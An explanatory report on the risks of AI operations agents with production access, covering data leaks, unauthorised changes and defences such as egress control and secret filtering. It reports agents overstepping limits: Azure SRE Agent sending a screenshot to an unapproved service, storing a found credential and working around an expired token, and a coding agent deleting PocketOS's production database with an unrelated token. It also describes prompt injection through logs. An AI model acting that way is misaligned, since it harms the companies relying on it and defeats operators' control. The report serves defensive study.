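# Data leaks and unauthorised changes by AI tools with access to production systems

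## What operations AI is and what it can reach

Operations AI is an AI agent that investigates, and sometimes repairs, faults in running computer systems. It takes over part of the job of the on-call engineer, who gets called at night when a website slows down or a payment service stops responding. Researchers mostly discuss it as part of AIOps ("AI for IT operations"), an older and broader term that also covers statistical tools for spotting unusual patterns in measurements. The newer agents run on large language models. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) calls a system "agentic" when it keeps track of its state across steps, selects its own tools or actions and carries out plans of several steps, possibly with a person approving some of them.

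How useful such an agent is depends on what it can access. It has to read a website's records to find out why the site is slow, and it has to be able to change the site to repair it. It works on production systems, meaning the live systems and data that customers depend on, rather than test or staging copies. A company that gives an agent this access therefore has to worry that it will leak data or make unauthorised changes.

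### One fault, from alert to repair

Suppose a web shop's pages have started to load slowly. The shop's programs share a pool of 200 connections to the database that holds its orders and stock. That afternoon, the developers released a new version of the checkout program with a bug that stops it from returning its connection to the pool when a payment fails. By evening, failed payments have used up the pool, and all other requests have to wait for a free connection.

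*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a security study of these agents by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, divides an agent's work into activation, analysis and solution submission. Activation usually starts with an alert. The shop's monitoring service raises one when pages take longer than two seconds to load. Elsewhere the trigger might be a statistical detector, a ticket, or an engineer's message to a bot in the company chat.

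Analysis is a loop between two pieces of software, the model and the harness. The model takes in text and produces text; on its own it can't query a database or restart anything. The harness is ordinary software that runs the loop, supplies the model's tools and credentials, and applies policy. To get a fact, the model writes a tool call, which is a single request to run a command or query, or to call a programming interface. The harness checks the request against its rules, runs it, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

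Most of the early calls fetch telemetry, the records a running system makes about itself. It comes in three forms: logs (text records of single events), metrics (measurements over time) and traces (the path of one request through the programs that handle it). In the shop, the first call fetches metrics, which show all 200 connections in use. The second searches the logs and finds hundreds of lines about programs that timed out while waiting for a connection. The third fetches traces, which point to the checkout program. The fourth lists recent releases, and the fifth fetches the code that changed that afternoon.

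Then the agent reports a cause and a remedy to a person or to another agent that carries out the repair. Choosing a remedy takes some judgement even here. Restarting the checkout program frees the connections at once, but it may cut off customers who are halfway through paying, and the connection pool will fill up again. A larger pool delays the problem but puts more load on a database that may not have enough memory. Going back to yesterday's version removes the bug, along with anything else the developers have shipped since.

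Each of these calls needs a credential, a key or token that proves the caller's identity to the other system. The caller's role then determines what it can do. A role is a named set of permissions in a cloud account that a person or program can take on. If the shop gives its agent a role that only covers reading metrics and settings, the agent can still find the bug, but the cloud provider will refuse a restart. If the role also covers restarts, the provider will carry one out whenever the harness sends a valid request, even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. Many agents also get a shell, a general command line on the machine itself, which makes it much harder to list in advance what they can do.

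### What a deployment connects to

The security documentation for DevOps Agent, a product from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, gives a fair idea of what such an agent can reach. The agent takes on a primary role in the customer's main cloud account and secondary roles in any other accounts the customer connects. It can also connect to code repositories on GitHub and GitLab, the ticketing system ServiceNow, the chat service Slack, and the monitoring services Datadog, Dynatrace, New Relic and Splunk. Customers can add MCP servers, which use the Model Context Protocol to give an agent outside tools or data. The web shop might add one for its payment provider so that the agent can look up failed payments. Bilal and colleagues' wider inventory also includes the pipelines that release new software and the controllers that steer network traffic.

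Security engineers would class the shop's first worry, that data could reach people or places with no right to it, as a risk to confidentiality. The second is a risk to integrity, because something could alter the shop's code, settings or records, and to availability, because something could stop the shop from serving customers. Deleting the orders table damages both. Restarting the wrong database may affect only availability, and perhaps only for a few minutes.

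An attacker may be able to influence the agent through any source it reads. The shop's logs record what visitors type into its search box, so a stranger without an account can put text in front of the model. Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, meant to change what the model does. It can work because instructions and evidence reach the model as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell which words come from someone entitled to give instructions. Pasquini and colleagues, whose experiments got misleading text into telemetry from outside, call the attack indirect when the text is in a source the model consults, such as a web page or a database.

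AWS says its agent reads sources including logs and resource tags (labels that staff attach to servers and other cloud resources), and asks customers to make sure that all connected sources are trustworthy. Operators of public websites will struggle to do this, because much of what their logs record is the behaviour of strangers.

Data can leave through any tool the agent can call, because the model writes the text of each call after reading everything that came before. That text may become a ticket, a chat message or a comment on code. Even a search sends its terms to whichever server answers it. Data can leak this way without an attacker. AWS says that DevOps Agent does not filter personal information when it summarises what it has gathered, and recommends that customers redact this information before it reaches their logs. If a buyer's home address is in the shop's error log, it can appear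 in the incident summary on Slack. Before the shop installed the agent, an engineer usually had to copy text from the logs into Slack by hand.

For the web shop, the traffic in each direction looks roughly like this:

| Connected system | What the agent reads there | What a call could send or change there |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring service | Logs, metrics and traces, including text from visitors | Search terms; alert rules |
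| Cloud account | Settings, resource tags, records of past changes | Restarts, capacity, settings, permissions |
| Code repository | Code, commit messages, comments | Comments, proposed changes, new code |
| Ticketing system | Fault reports from staff and perhaps customers | New tickets and updates |
| Chat | Questions and instructions from staff | Summaries that a whole channel can read |
| MCP server for the payment provider | Whatever the provider's tool returns | Whatever the provider's tool accepts |

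The permissions that the company grants and the tools that the vendor supplies determine how much of the right-hand column is open to the AI. AWS says its agent's own tools cannot change resources, except to open tickets and support cases, but warns that custom tools from MCP servers may lack the same controls.

### Advice, approval and action

Companies run operations agents in three ways. An advice-only agent diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair, which an engineer carries out. An agent that acts after approval prepares the repair and waits for a person to accept it before the harness runs it. An agent that acts without approval diagnoses the fault and carries out the repair within any limits the company has set.

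Pasquini and colleagues distinguish only two modes, human-in-the-loop and fully autonomous, and in their human-in-the-loop mode the person performs the repair. Action after approval needs its own category because the agent's harness already has a credential that can make the change. An agent that only gives advice needs no such permission, since the engineer who restores yesterday's checkout program uses their own credentials. In action after approval, an approval gate holds a proposed action until an entitled person accepts or refuses it. If somebody configures the gate too loosely, or a tool call bypasses it, the credential still works and the change can go through without that person's approval.

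Bilal and colleagues put this more formally. They picture autonomy as a ladder and define each rung as

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

where the first term is the set of tools that can only read, the second is the set of tools that can change something, and *G* is the set of gates that the agent cannot bypass, such as policy checks, approvals and rules for undoing a change. They also separate the ability to propose a change from the ability to execute it, so a system may draft a new configuration without having permission to apply it. The definition is handy because it describes the surrounding system and leaves out how clever the model is. Putting a better model into the same harness does not move the agent up a rung.

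A literature review of 185 records found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose. The evidence was much less complete for systems that came closer to changing configurations and running repairs on their own.

One agent can work in all three ways. The web shop might let the agent restart the checkout program without approval, require approval before it restores an older version, and let it only give advice about the database. The company would then have trouble giving a single answer to a survey question about how autonomous its agents are.

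### How much autonomy companies grant

The best figures from outside the monitoring industry cover all kinds of AI agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study by Pan and colleagues, found that 68% of deployed agents run fewer than 10 steps before a person has to intervene, and 47% run fewer than five. The team surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 case studies across 26 domains, according to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a workflow its developers had set in advance. The step counts suggest close supervision, but they are only a rough guide to risk because a single step can do harm. The web shop's agent, which took five harmless steps to find its bug, could restart the wrong machine in one.

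More recently, in late April 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 1,100 developers and other professionals. In its report, *Agents on a leash* (2026), 60% of respondents said they block agents from making unapproved system changes, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Most respondents were software developers, so the answers probably reflect writing code more than repairing live systems.

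Three other companies have asked questions more directly about operations. All three sell monitoring or infrastructure products, so they stand to gain if customers adopt agents and then buy tools to supervise them.

For its *2026 State of Application Strategy Report* (2026), F5, which sells equipment and software for delivering and securing applications, asked more than 1,100 IT decision makers how they use AI to automate IT operations. Respondents could pick several answers, and 66% chose automatic adjustment of policies and configurations to meet service targets (the report's own summary says 64%), 59% chose suggestions for such adjustments, and 2% said they do not use AI for automation. Three-quarters of respondents came from organisations with annual revenues of $1 billion to $10 billion. The question is about "AI", which need not mean an agent with a language model; respondents might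 well have counted a program that adds servers when it predicts heavy traffic. F5 adds that companies limit fully autonomous action to tasks with measurable and reversible effects, which is plausible, but none of the published answer options mentions reversibility.

Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,300 practitioners and leaders, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, asked how valuable various uses of AI in respondents' monitoring platforms would be, including autonomous actions such as automatic repairs. About 77% called autonomous actions at least somewhat valuable and 15% were sceptical, compared with 4% to 5% who were sceptical of each of the other uses. These figures don't show how many respondents allow AI to take such actions.

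The figures in Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) need the most care. The company, another seller of monitoring software, surveyed 919 senior leaders at large enterprises in November and December 2025 about agents in every part of the business. The report's headline figure is that humans verify 69% of decisions by agents. Elsewhere it says that humans validate decisions "for more than two-thirds of respondents", which is a share of respondents, not of decisions. The report doesn't include the question wording, so readers can't tell which one Dynatrace measured. It also says that 13% of organisations are building only autonomous agents, 23% only supervised ones, and 64% both. Dynatrace's press release (2026) says instead that only 13% use fully autonomous agents, although by the report's figures 77% are building at least some.

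A separate Dynatrace (2026) survey, published in August with answers from October 2025 to January 2026, comes closest to the subject. Half of the site reliability engineers (the staff who keep production running) said they use AI for automated incident response, though that could mean anything from sorting alerts to repairing servers.

Averaging these numbers or reading a trend into them would be a mistake, because no two of the surveys asked the same question of the same kind of people. The results may also conflict less than they seem to. If a company counts a policy signed off months ago as approval, it can let software adjust its server capacity all day, as two-thirds of F5's respondents say they do, and still block every unapproved change, as most of Stack Overflow's respondents say they do.

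## Data exfiltration: how information can leave through an operations agent

Data exfiltration is the movement of data, intended or not, to a person, service or store that is not entitled to hold it. Many people use the term only for theft, such as an intruder copying a customer list. The wider definition suits operations AI better because an agent can leak the same list by mistake and leave the company with much the same problem.

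A holder is entitled to data if someone with authority over it has allowed that holder to have it, through a contract, a permission or a policy. This entitlement covers only particular data. A web shop's payment provider, for example, may hold buyers' card numbers but not staff passwords. To judge a transfer, a security team therefore needs to know both what data moved and where it ended up.

An agent's data can end up in five kinds of place:

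| Destination | Example at the web shop | Does it count as exfiltration? |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider under contract | Log lines go to the company that runs the model | Only if the contract doesn't cover this data, use or location |
| Unvetted outside service | A screenshot goes to a free website that reads text from images | Yes, because nobody at the shop has agreed to it |
| The agent's own memory and reports | An incident summary quotes the database password | Yes, unless the shop has cleared that store for passwords |
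| Colleague without clearance | A buyer's address appears in a Slack channel that the marketing team reads | Yes, if their work gives them no right to the address |
| Outsider | Order records appear on a public web page | Yes |

One piece of data can reach several of these places within minutes. A buyer's address in the error log, for example, goes to the model provider when the agent reads the log, and to Slack when the harness posts the incident summary. The shop may have a good contract with the provider and still have leaked the address to everyone in the channel.

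### Two leaks without an attacker

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's operations AI for its Azure cloud (SRE stands for site reliability engineering). After running it in production for a year, Microsoft described four incidents that led it to redesign the agent. Two of them involved data ending up in the wrong place. Microsoft gives no dates and no count of similar events, so the incidents don't show how common such leaks are. They are still good evidence of how leaks happen, since a vendor has little reason to invent embarrassing failures of its own product.

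In one incident, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert, but it had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, sent the image there, and read the text that came back. Microsoft had instructed the agent in its prompt not to send data out like this, but nothing on the network stopped the request.

This was exfiltration, because the image went to a service that nobody at Microsoft had approved to hold it. No customers were harmed, because it was a test image. A screenshot from a real alert might show account numbers or an administrator's page, and the same steps would have put it on a stranger's server, perhaps with a copy in the server's logs. A hurried engineer might have used the same website, since text recognition is an ordinary service, and that would also have been a leak.

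In the other incident, the agent was carrying out an investigation when it found a credential that somebody had left in a customer's code repository. The agent repeated the credential in its report and stored a copy in memory, with a note not to use it.

This is a less clear case of exfiltration. Nobody had decided that investigation summaries or the agent's memory should hold live credentials, so by the definition used here, both stores were wrong holders and the agent exfiltrated the credential to them. Microsoft adds that neither place is in anyone's "rotation playbook", the procedure staff follow to replace credentials so that old copies stop working. Microsoft doesn't report that the credential left its systems, and some security teams would call the incident an exposure because they keep "exfiltration" for data that leaves the organisation. Whether the credential also reached anyone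 not entitled to it depends on who could open the two stores.

Copies like these can last a long time. According to Microsoft's *Data Privacy and Residency*, the agent keeps a conversation until someone deletes it or the agent. It keeps a user's memories until the user tells it to forget them, and "session insights" until someone deletes the whole agent. AWS keeps a journal of every reasoning step its DevOps Agent takes, and the agent cannot alter the entries afterwards. This prevents a manipulated agent from erasing evidence of what it did, but it would also prevent an agent from removing a password it had written into the journal.

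In both of Microsoft's incidents the agent was trying to do its job, and its treatment of the credential even looks careful, but good intent doesn't change where the copies are. The text-recognition service received the image regardless of why the agent sent it. The note in memory might influence a model that reads it later, but it wouldn't stop a person who found the password there. Much as after a theft, staff have to find the copies, replace the credential, and work out who could have seen it. Intent matters more when the company decides how to prevent a repeat, because the measures that stop a thief may not stop a mistake by an agent trying to help.

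In September 2026, researchers at the security company Glow found the same pattern as in the screenshot incident, on a large scale. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots to proposed code changes. GitHub accepted those images only through a web browser, and the agents worked from a command line, so some agents put the screenshots in public repositories and linked to them. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes one case at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, where the images showed a utility company's billing records.

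Glow sells security products for this kind of problem, but it also reproduced the behaviour in a test with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The count covers coding agents, mostly helping developers with unreleased work, so it doesn't show how often operations agents leak. As in Microsoft's screenshot incident, the cause was that the agent lacked a tool for an ordinary part of its task and found a substitute on the public internet.

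The agents could also save what they had learned, which made the problem worse. At one software vendor, Markovic reports, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Security teams had trouble seeing the cases because 93% of them, across all the organisations, were in repositories under employees' own usernames, outside the company's GitHub account.

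### What the model provider may hold

An agent that uses a hosted model has to send the provider much of what it reads. This is not exfiltration if the company has agreed to it, but the transfer may go beyond what the company agreed to, especially in where the data is processed. A web shop that has promised its German buyers that their data will stay in the European Union can't let its agent send their addresses to a data centre in Virginia, even if it trusts the provider.

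Azure SRE Agent can use models from OpenAI, hosted on Azure, or from Anthropic. Microsoft makes OpenAI the default for customers in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, and Anthropic the default in most other regions. Anthropic works under Microsoft's data-protection terms, and neither company trains models on the customers' data. But if a customer uses Anthropic, the prompts, responses and agent's analysis of cloud resources may go to the United States for processing. Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data within the EU does not apply if they choose Anthropic.

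On its *Data Privacy and Residency* page, Microsoft says data does not leave the customer's region unless the customer sets up cross-region integrations. The two statements are compatible only if this promise covers stored data but not processing by the model. A customer in Asia who kept the default settings and read only this page could easily conclude, wrongly, that their data stays in the region.

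AWS draws the distinction more clearly. Its DevOps Agent stores data in the region where the customer sets it up, but may process prompts elsewhere:

| Where the request starts | Where AWS processes the prompt |
|---|---|
| European Union, United States, Australia or Japan | Within the same area |
| Singapore, Mumbai or São Paulo | Any region in the world, chosen automatically |
| Anywhere else | The United States, by default |

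Many companies use AWS's policy tools to keep their content in certain regions. AWS says these policies do not affect DevOps Agent or Bedrock, the service that runs its models. A security lead who relies on those policies must therefore decide separately whether the agent's processing locations are acceptable. AWS does not use the agent's data to train models.

A provider's promise not to train on a company's data doesn't limit what data leaves the company. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the coding tool Grok Build uploaded whole code repositories, including their history, to its provider, even after users had switched off the setting "Improve the model". That setting controlled training and had no effect on the upload. A repository's history can contain credentials that developers deleted from the current version years ago. The provider needed only some of the code to do its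 job.

Data can also leak from a provider that was entitled to receive it. Together AI, which runs models for other companies, had stored samples of its customers' prompts in a private repository for software testing. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the company disclosed in November 2026 that one of its coding agents had published a credential for that repository, and that an intruder had used it to download the samples. If a customer had run its operations agent on such a service, the prompts could have included the customer's logs.

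### A flaw that let outsiders watch

Data can also leak through the service that runs an agent, even if the agent works as intended. On 2 April 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw of this kind in Azure SRE Agent as CVE-2026-32173. The flaw let outsiders watch the agent's activity and see credentials. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) credits Yanir Tsarimi of the security company Enclave with finding the flaw, and places it in a gateway built on SignalR, Microsoft's software for sending live updates to connected programs. The gateway did not properly check who was connecting.

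Microsoft rated the flaw Critical on its own scale and gave it 8.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where that score counts as High. The score reflects an attack that is simple, works over a network, and needs neither existing privileges nor a mistake by a user. It also reflects a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability, meaning an outsider could obtain information but not change it.

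Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers when it published the advisory, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory listed no known exploitation. The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded none in an assessment attached to Microsoft's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, but it judged that an attacker could automate the attack. The advisory gives no date for when the flaw first appeared, so customers can't tell from it which of their past investigations could have been viewed.

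Someone watching an operations agent can learn more than someone who has broken into a single monitoring tool. A web shop's logs, code, settings and tickets normally sit in separate systems with separate logins. The agent collects the relevant parts of each, puts them in order, and explains in plain language how the systems fit together and where they are weak. That explanation would also help an intruder. This is a reason to protect the agent's sessions at least as well as the most sensitive system it reads.

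In August, *CVSS 9.9 Flaw in Azure SRE Agent Breaks OBO Flow* (Callahan, 2026) reported a later, separate flaw in the same product that let attackers get past the limits on the agent's authority.

### The three-condition argument

The best-known account of how attackers steal data through agents is *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Willison argues that an agent is vulnerable to this kind of theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world.

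In this kind of prompt injection, an attacker gets the model to read text that asks for private data. The theft succeeds only if the agent can also access that data and send it to the attacker. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the route the agent could use to send data out.

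Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the argument into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers an agent that can restart a database but can't send a message anywhere. The rule therefore helps defend against sabotage as well as theft.

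An operations agent usually has all three properties. At the web shop, the logs contain text that visitors typed into the search box, the agent can read order records, and it posts to Slack. The shop could follow Meta's rule by removing one property, but each is hard to give up. Meta suggests filtering inputs by author, which works for code from known colleagues but less well when a stranger's search crashed the site, because the agent needs that text to find the fault. An agent without access to production data can't investigate most production faults. That leaves the third property, and Meta accepts an agent that can send messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

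Microsoft's incidents also make it possible to test the conditions one by one.

**Private data.** An operations agent can meet this condition even without access to the customer database. Logs can contain addresses and passwords, and Azure SRE Agent found its credential in a code repository. It is safer to assume that anything an operations agent reads contains private data.

**Untrusted content.** An attacker needs a way to instruct the agent, so theft takes all three conditions, but an agent can leak data by mistake with only two. Azure SRE Agent had private data and a way to send it out, and it uploaded the screenshot without any hostile text telling it to. Meta lists mistakes by agents among the risks that its rule does not cover, so the incident doesn't refute the rule, but a company could follow the rule fully and still have the same leak. The upload also created a new source of untrusted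 content, since the agent read whatever text the unknown service sent back.

Willison calls the possible ways for data to leave "almost limitless" and counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer a link for a user to click. Operations agents also have less noticeable routes. AWS's agent can open tickets and send updates to Slack even when its access to the cloud account is read-only. Azure SRE Agent can create tickets, write comments and update pages in Atlassian's Jira and Confluence if a customer connects it to them, according to a guide on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog. The permissions of the account the agent uses limit where it can write, but people who can read those tickets and pages may not be authorised to see the information it puts there.

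The credential was stored in the agent's own memory, where it didn't belong, without any external communication. Memory also weakens a rule that applies to each session separately. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, so the model starts without the earlier text. If the harness loads a saved password into that window, the agent starts with private data that nobody meant to give it.

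### Blocking connections by default

Egress control limits which network destinations an agent can send data to, using rules enforced outside the agent. The strict version blocks all connections except those to destinations someone has approved. It would have stopped the screenshot from leaving, regardless of the model's output.

When the leak happened, Azure SRE Agent ran model-written code on the same machine as its harness, with that machine's network access. Microsoft has since moved that code and the agent's tools into a separate small virtual machine for each agent. A boundary that the model can't change blocks outgoing connections from this machine by default. The agent can still try to contact the text-recognition service, but the request fails. Blocking the connection is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt, which Microsoft had already tried, because it doesn't depend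 on the model complying.

The rules can only be as strict as the agent's work allows. Azure SRE Agent has to reach GitHub, Azure and the servers that supply software packages, and Microsoft warns that a thief might send stolen credentials to those same places. A rule that allowed all of GitHub would have let through every PixelLeak screenshot. The rule has to distinguish the shop's private repository from a public one on the same site, which is harder than approving a web address. Microsoft addresses this by keeping credentials outside the virtual machine and releasing each one for a single approved destination, such as one named repository.

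If the shop approves a connection to an MCP server run by another company, the shop's egress rules can detect data going to that server but can't control where the server sends it next. The server's tools may also change after approval. Microsoft reports that it recently closed a gap that let an MCP server expand what it offered after setup without anyone noticing. It also reports a gap in which an action blocked in one tool was still possible through a different route.

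Egress control also doesn't stop data from leaving through approved routes. The agent still sends incident summaries to Slack, tickets to ServiceNow and prompts to the model provider. A company can limit who reads the channel or have a person check drafts, but that person has to notice one address in a page of log lines, possibly in the middle of the night.

Blocking the connection also leaves the agent with a screenshot it can't read. The company would do well to supply an approved way to do what the agent was attempting, in this case a text-recognition tool covered by a contract. Otherwise the investigation may stall, or the agent may look for another route that isn't blocked.

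In November 2026, Microsoft announced a version of its agent that combines several restrictions. It was still in preview and runs on demand in the web portal for Azure Container Apps, a service for hosting programs. The agent asks before it reads anything and sees only what the user already has permission to see. The user can review data before sharing it. The agent works in an isolated environment with restricted outbound network access. Microsoft deletes this environment at the end of the session, leaving only a transcript that the user can download. These restrictions address most of the routes in this section, including leaks through the agent's memory and to colleagues without clearance. But a person has to be present throughout, so the agent can't take over an investigation while the on-call engineer is asleep.

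### Removing secrets and personal data

The stored credential needs a different remedy, because the agent copied it along routes it was supposed to use. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes sensitive values from tool output before the model reads it. If the shop's agent opened a settings file, the harness would pass on the database's name and size but not its password.

The filter has to work at this point because a model can repeat anything in the text it has read. Microsoft explains that by the time the agent wrote its note never to use the credential, the credential had already spread to its memory, its investigation notes and other agents working under it. Keeping the agent's own credentials out of its environment would not have helped, since this one belonged to a customer and arrived as ordinary data.

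An agent can collect sensitive data without anyone asking for it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, collected all the variables on the computer instead, and exposed live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over 10 sessions. A filter on tool output could help because it works even when the agent reads far more than it needs.

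Microsoft describes the filter as an internal pilot and has published no results, so how much it catches is unknown. Microsoft's description also limits it to "recognized secrets". Many cloud keys are easy to spot because they have a fixed length and prefix, but a password made from a pet's name and a year looks like ordinary text.

Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of prompt injection attacks, because attackers can keep trying until they find the other 5%. This objection is weaker for a filter that catches accidental leaks. Nobody has disguised a password left in a log by mistake to get it past the filter, so catching 95 out of 100 would be a real improvement, though an attacker who had gained control of the agent could still get the other five.

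Leaks through images are harder to catch because the tools that find passwords in code don't look inside screenshots, as Heaton (2026) points out in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*. Models that read images can copy the sensitive text they contain. In *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 500 images, including chats, forms and dashboards, to test whether agents copy such text into their tool calls. They ran 100 of the images through four commercial systems, which had to either take notes or hand information to an outside party, and found that sensitive text did get copied. Giving Azure SRE Agent an approved image reader would have kept the screenshot away from the unknown website, but any password in it could still have ended up in the incident report.

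Personal data is a separate problem because a buyer's name or address doesn't look like a key. AWS's agent doesn't filter it from summaries, recommendations or chat replies, so the customer has to remove it before it enters the logs. This stops it from reaching the model provider, the agent's memory or Slack through the logs, and also protects the shop from leaks through people and older tools.

Keeping personal data out of the logs takes more work than adding a filter to the harness. The shop's developers have to find every place where their programs record personal data, including error messages that repeat whatever a buyer typed into a form. They also have to keep enough detail to investigate faults. Replacing a buyer's name with an order number would often be enough, as long as the agent can't use the number to look up the name.

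## Unauthorised changes: permission, instruction and judgement

An unauthorised action is a change that no entitled person requested or approved, even if the agent's credentials allowed it and it did no damage. If the web shop's agent deletes old log files while investigating slow pages, and nobody asked it to, the deletion is unauthorised even if nobody ever needs the files. If an engineer approves a restart and the site goes down, the restart was still authorised.

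People use the word for four different situations, and a control that catches one of them can let the others through:

| Situation | Example at the web shop | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The credentials forbid the action | The agent tries to restart the database with a role that can only read metrics | The cloud provider's permission check, which refuses the request and logs the refusal |
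| The credentials allow it, but nobody asked for it | Told to find out why pages are slow, the agent deletes old logs | A comparison of the action with the task, by a person or by separate software |
| Somebody asked for it, but its conditions were not met | Told to restart the checkout program once no payments are in progress, the agent restarts it without checking | A check that the evidence for each condition exists |
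| An attacker induced it | Text typed into the search box leads the agent to change a setting | A record of which text led to the call, and where that text came from |

A refused request leads to an unauthorised change only if the agent finds another way to make the change. Microsoft reports that Azure SRE Agent found a workaround in an early test. When its GitHub token expired, the agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code, prompted a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for reuse.

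If the role allows the action, the provider's log shows an ordinary valid request, so the reviewer has to know what the agent's task was. Even that may not be enough if somebody did ask for the action, because the command matches the request and only the missing evidence shows that something is wrong. An attacker can cause any of these situations. Microsoft points out that when the harness runs a command, one produced by the model's own error is identical to one from an attacker. A control at that point may stop the action, but it doesn't show whether an error or an attacker caused it.

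### PocketOS: a deletion nobody asked for

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor is a tool for writing code, but a credential on a PocketOS computer gave it access to the live system. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes the following steps:

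1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch.
3. To fix the mismatch, it set out to delete a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
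5. It sent Railway one deletion request. The token had authority over the whole account, and Railway's programming interface (API) did not ask for confirmation. The volume held production data.
6. The volume's backups disappeared with it.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Reports disagree about the date of the deletion, the length of the outage and how much data PocketOS got back. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page gives the same date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that day was a Saturday.

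In Crane's post, the often-repeated figure of 30 hours is the time that had passed without Railway being able to say whether it could recover the data. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* wrongly presents it as the length of the outage. Within those 30 hours, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, but without the bookings and sign-ups from the last three months. The complete outage was therefore shorter than that, though nobody has published its exact length. The recent data was missing for about two days.

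Railway restored the data on Sunday evening. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports Crane's statement that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got involved. Railway says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) calls the recovery apparently complete. Techzine, however, reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, but it doesn't mention Railway's restoration and probably relies on Crane's first account. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* does mention the restoration and still reports a three-month gap. That is the gap left by the old backup, so the outlet may have combined two stages of the story. A full recovery is more likely, since Crane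 and Railway both reported that the data was back.

### Whose fault the deletion was

Crane blames both suppliers, but Railway more. Railway's API deleted production data on a single request, its tokens were too powerful, and its documentation said that wiping a volume also wiped the backups. Crane accuses Cursor of advertising protections that failed to stop destructive commands. Crane later accepted part of the blame in a comment in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026): "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

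Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The API had treated the agent's request like one from any other authorised program. Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions, but the page for creating them didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters.

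The two accounts of the token conflict less than they seem to. Railway's narrower tokens limited access to one workspace, project or environment, but not to one kind of operation, such as changing domains, which is what Crane needed.

Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive looked for a public statement from Cursor or Anthropic and found none. Crane didn't say in the post whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running each command. If it had, Cursor's approval gate failed; otherwise, PocketOS was relying on written instructions to the model.

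Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. Its reply, which Crane calls a confession, listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated this reply from the conversation, which by then included the deletion and Crane's question, and it could have written an equally fluent explanation whether or not it was true. The reply is therefore not evidence of the agent's reasons. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also warned readers to be cautious, since some of the details came from the chatbot.

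Railway confirms the token, the request and the deletion, so much of the story doesn't depend on the reply. But the reply is the only published support for the claim that the agent mistook the volume for a staging one. The text the model wrote before sending the request would be better evidence, though still not conclusive, and Crane's post doesn't include it.

The reply does quote a rule that people can check. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent ignored an instruction not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them. But the rule the agent quoted covered destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Deleting a disk through a hosting company's API plainly violates the purpose of that rule, but not its wording.

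### A shutdown with two checks missing

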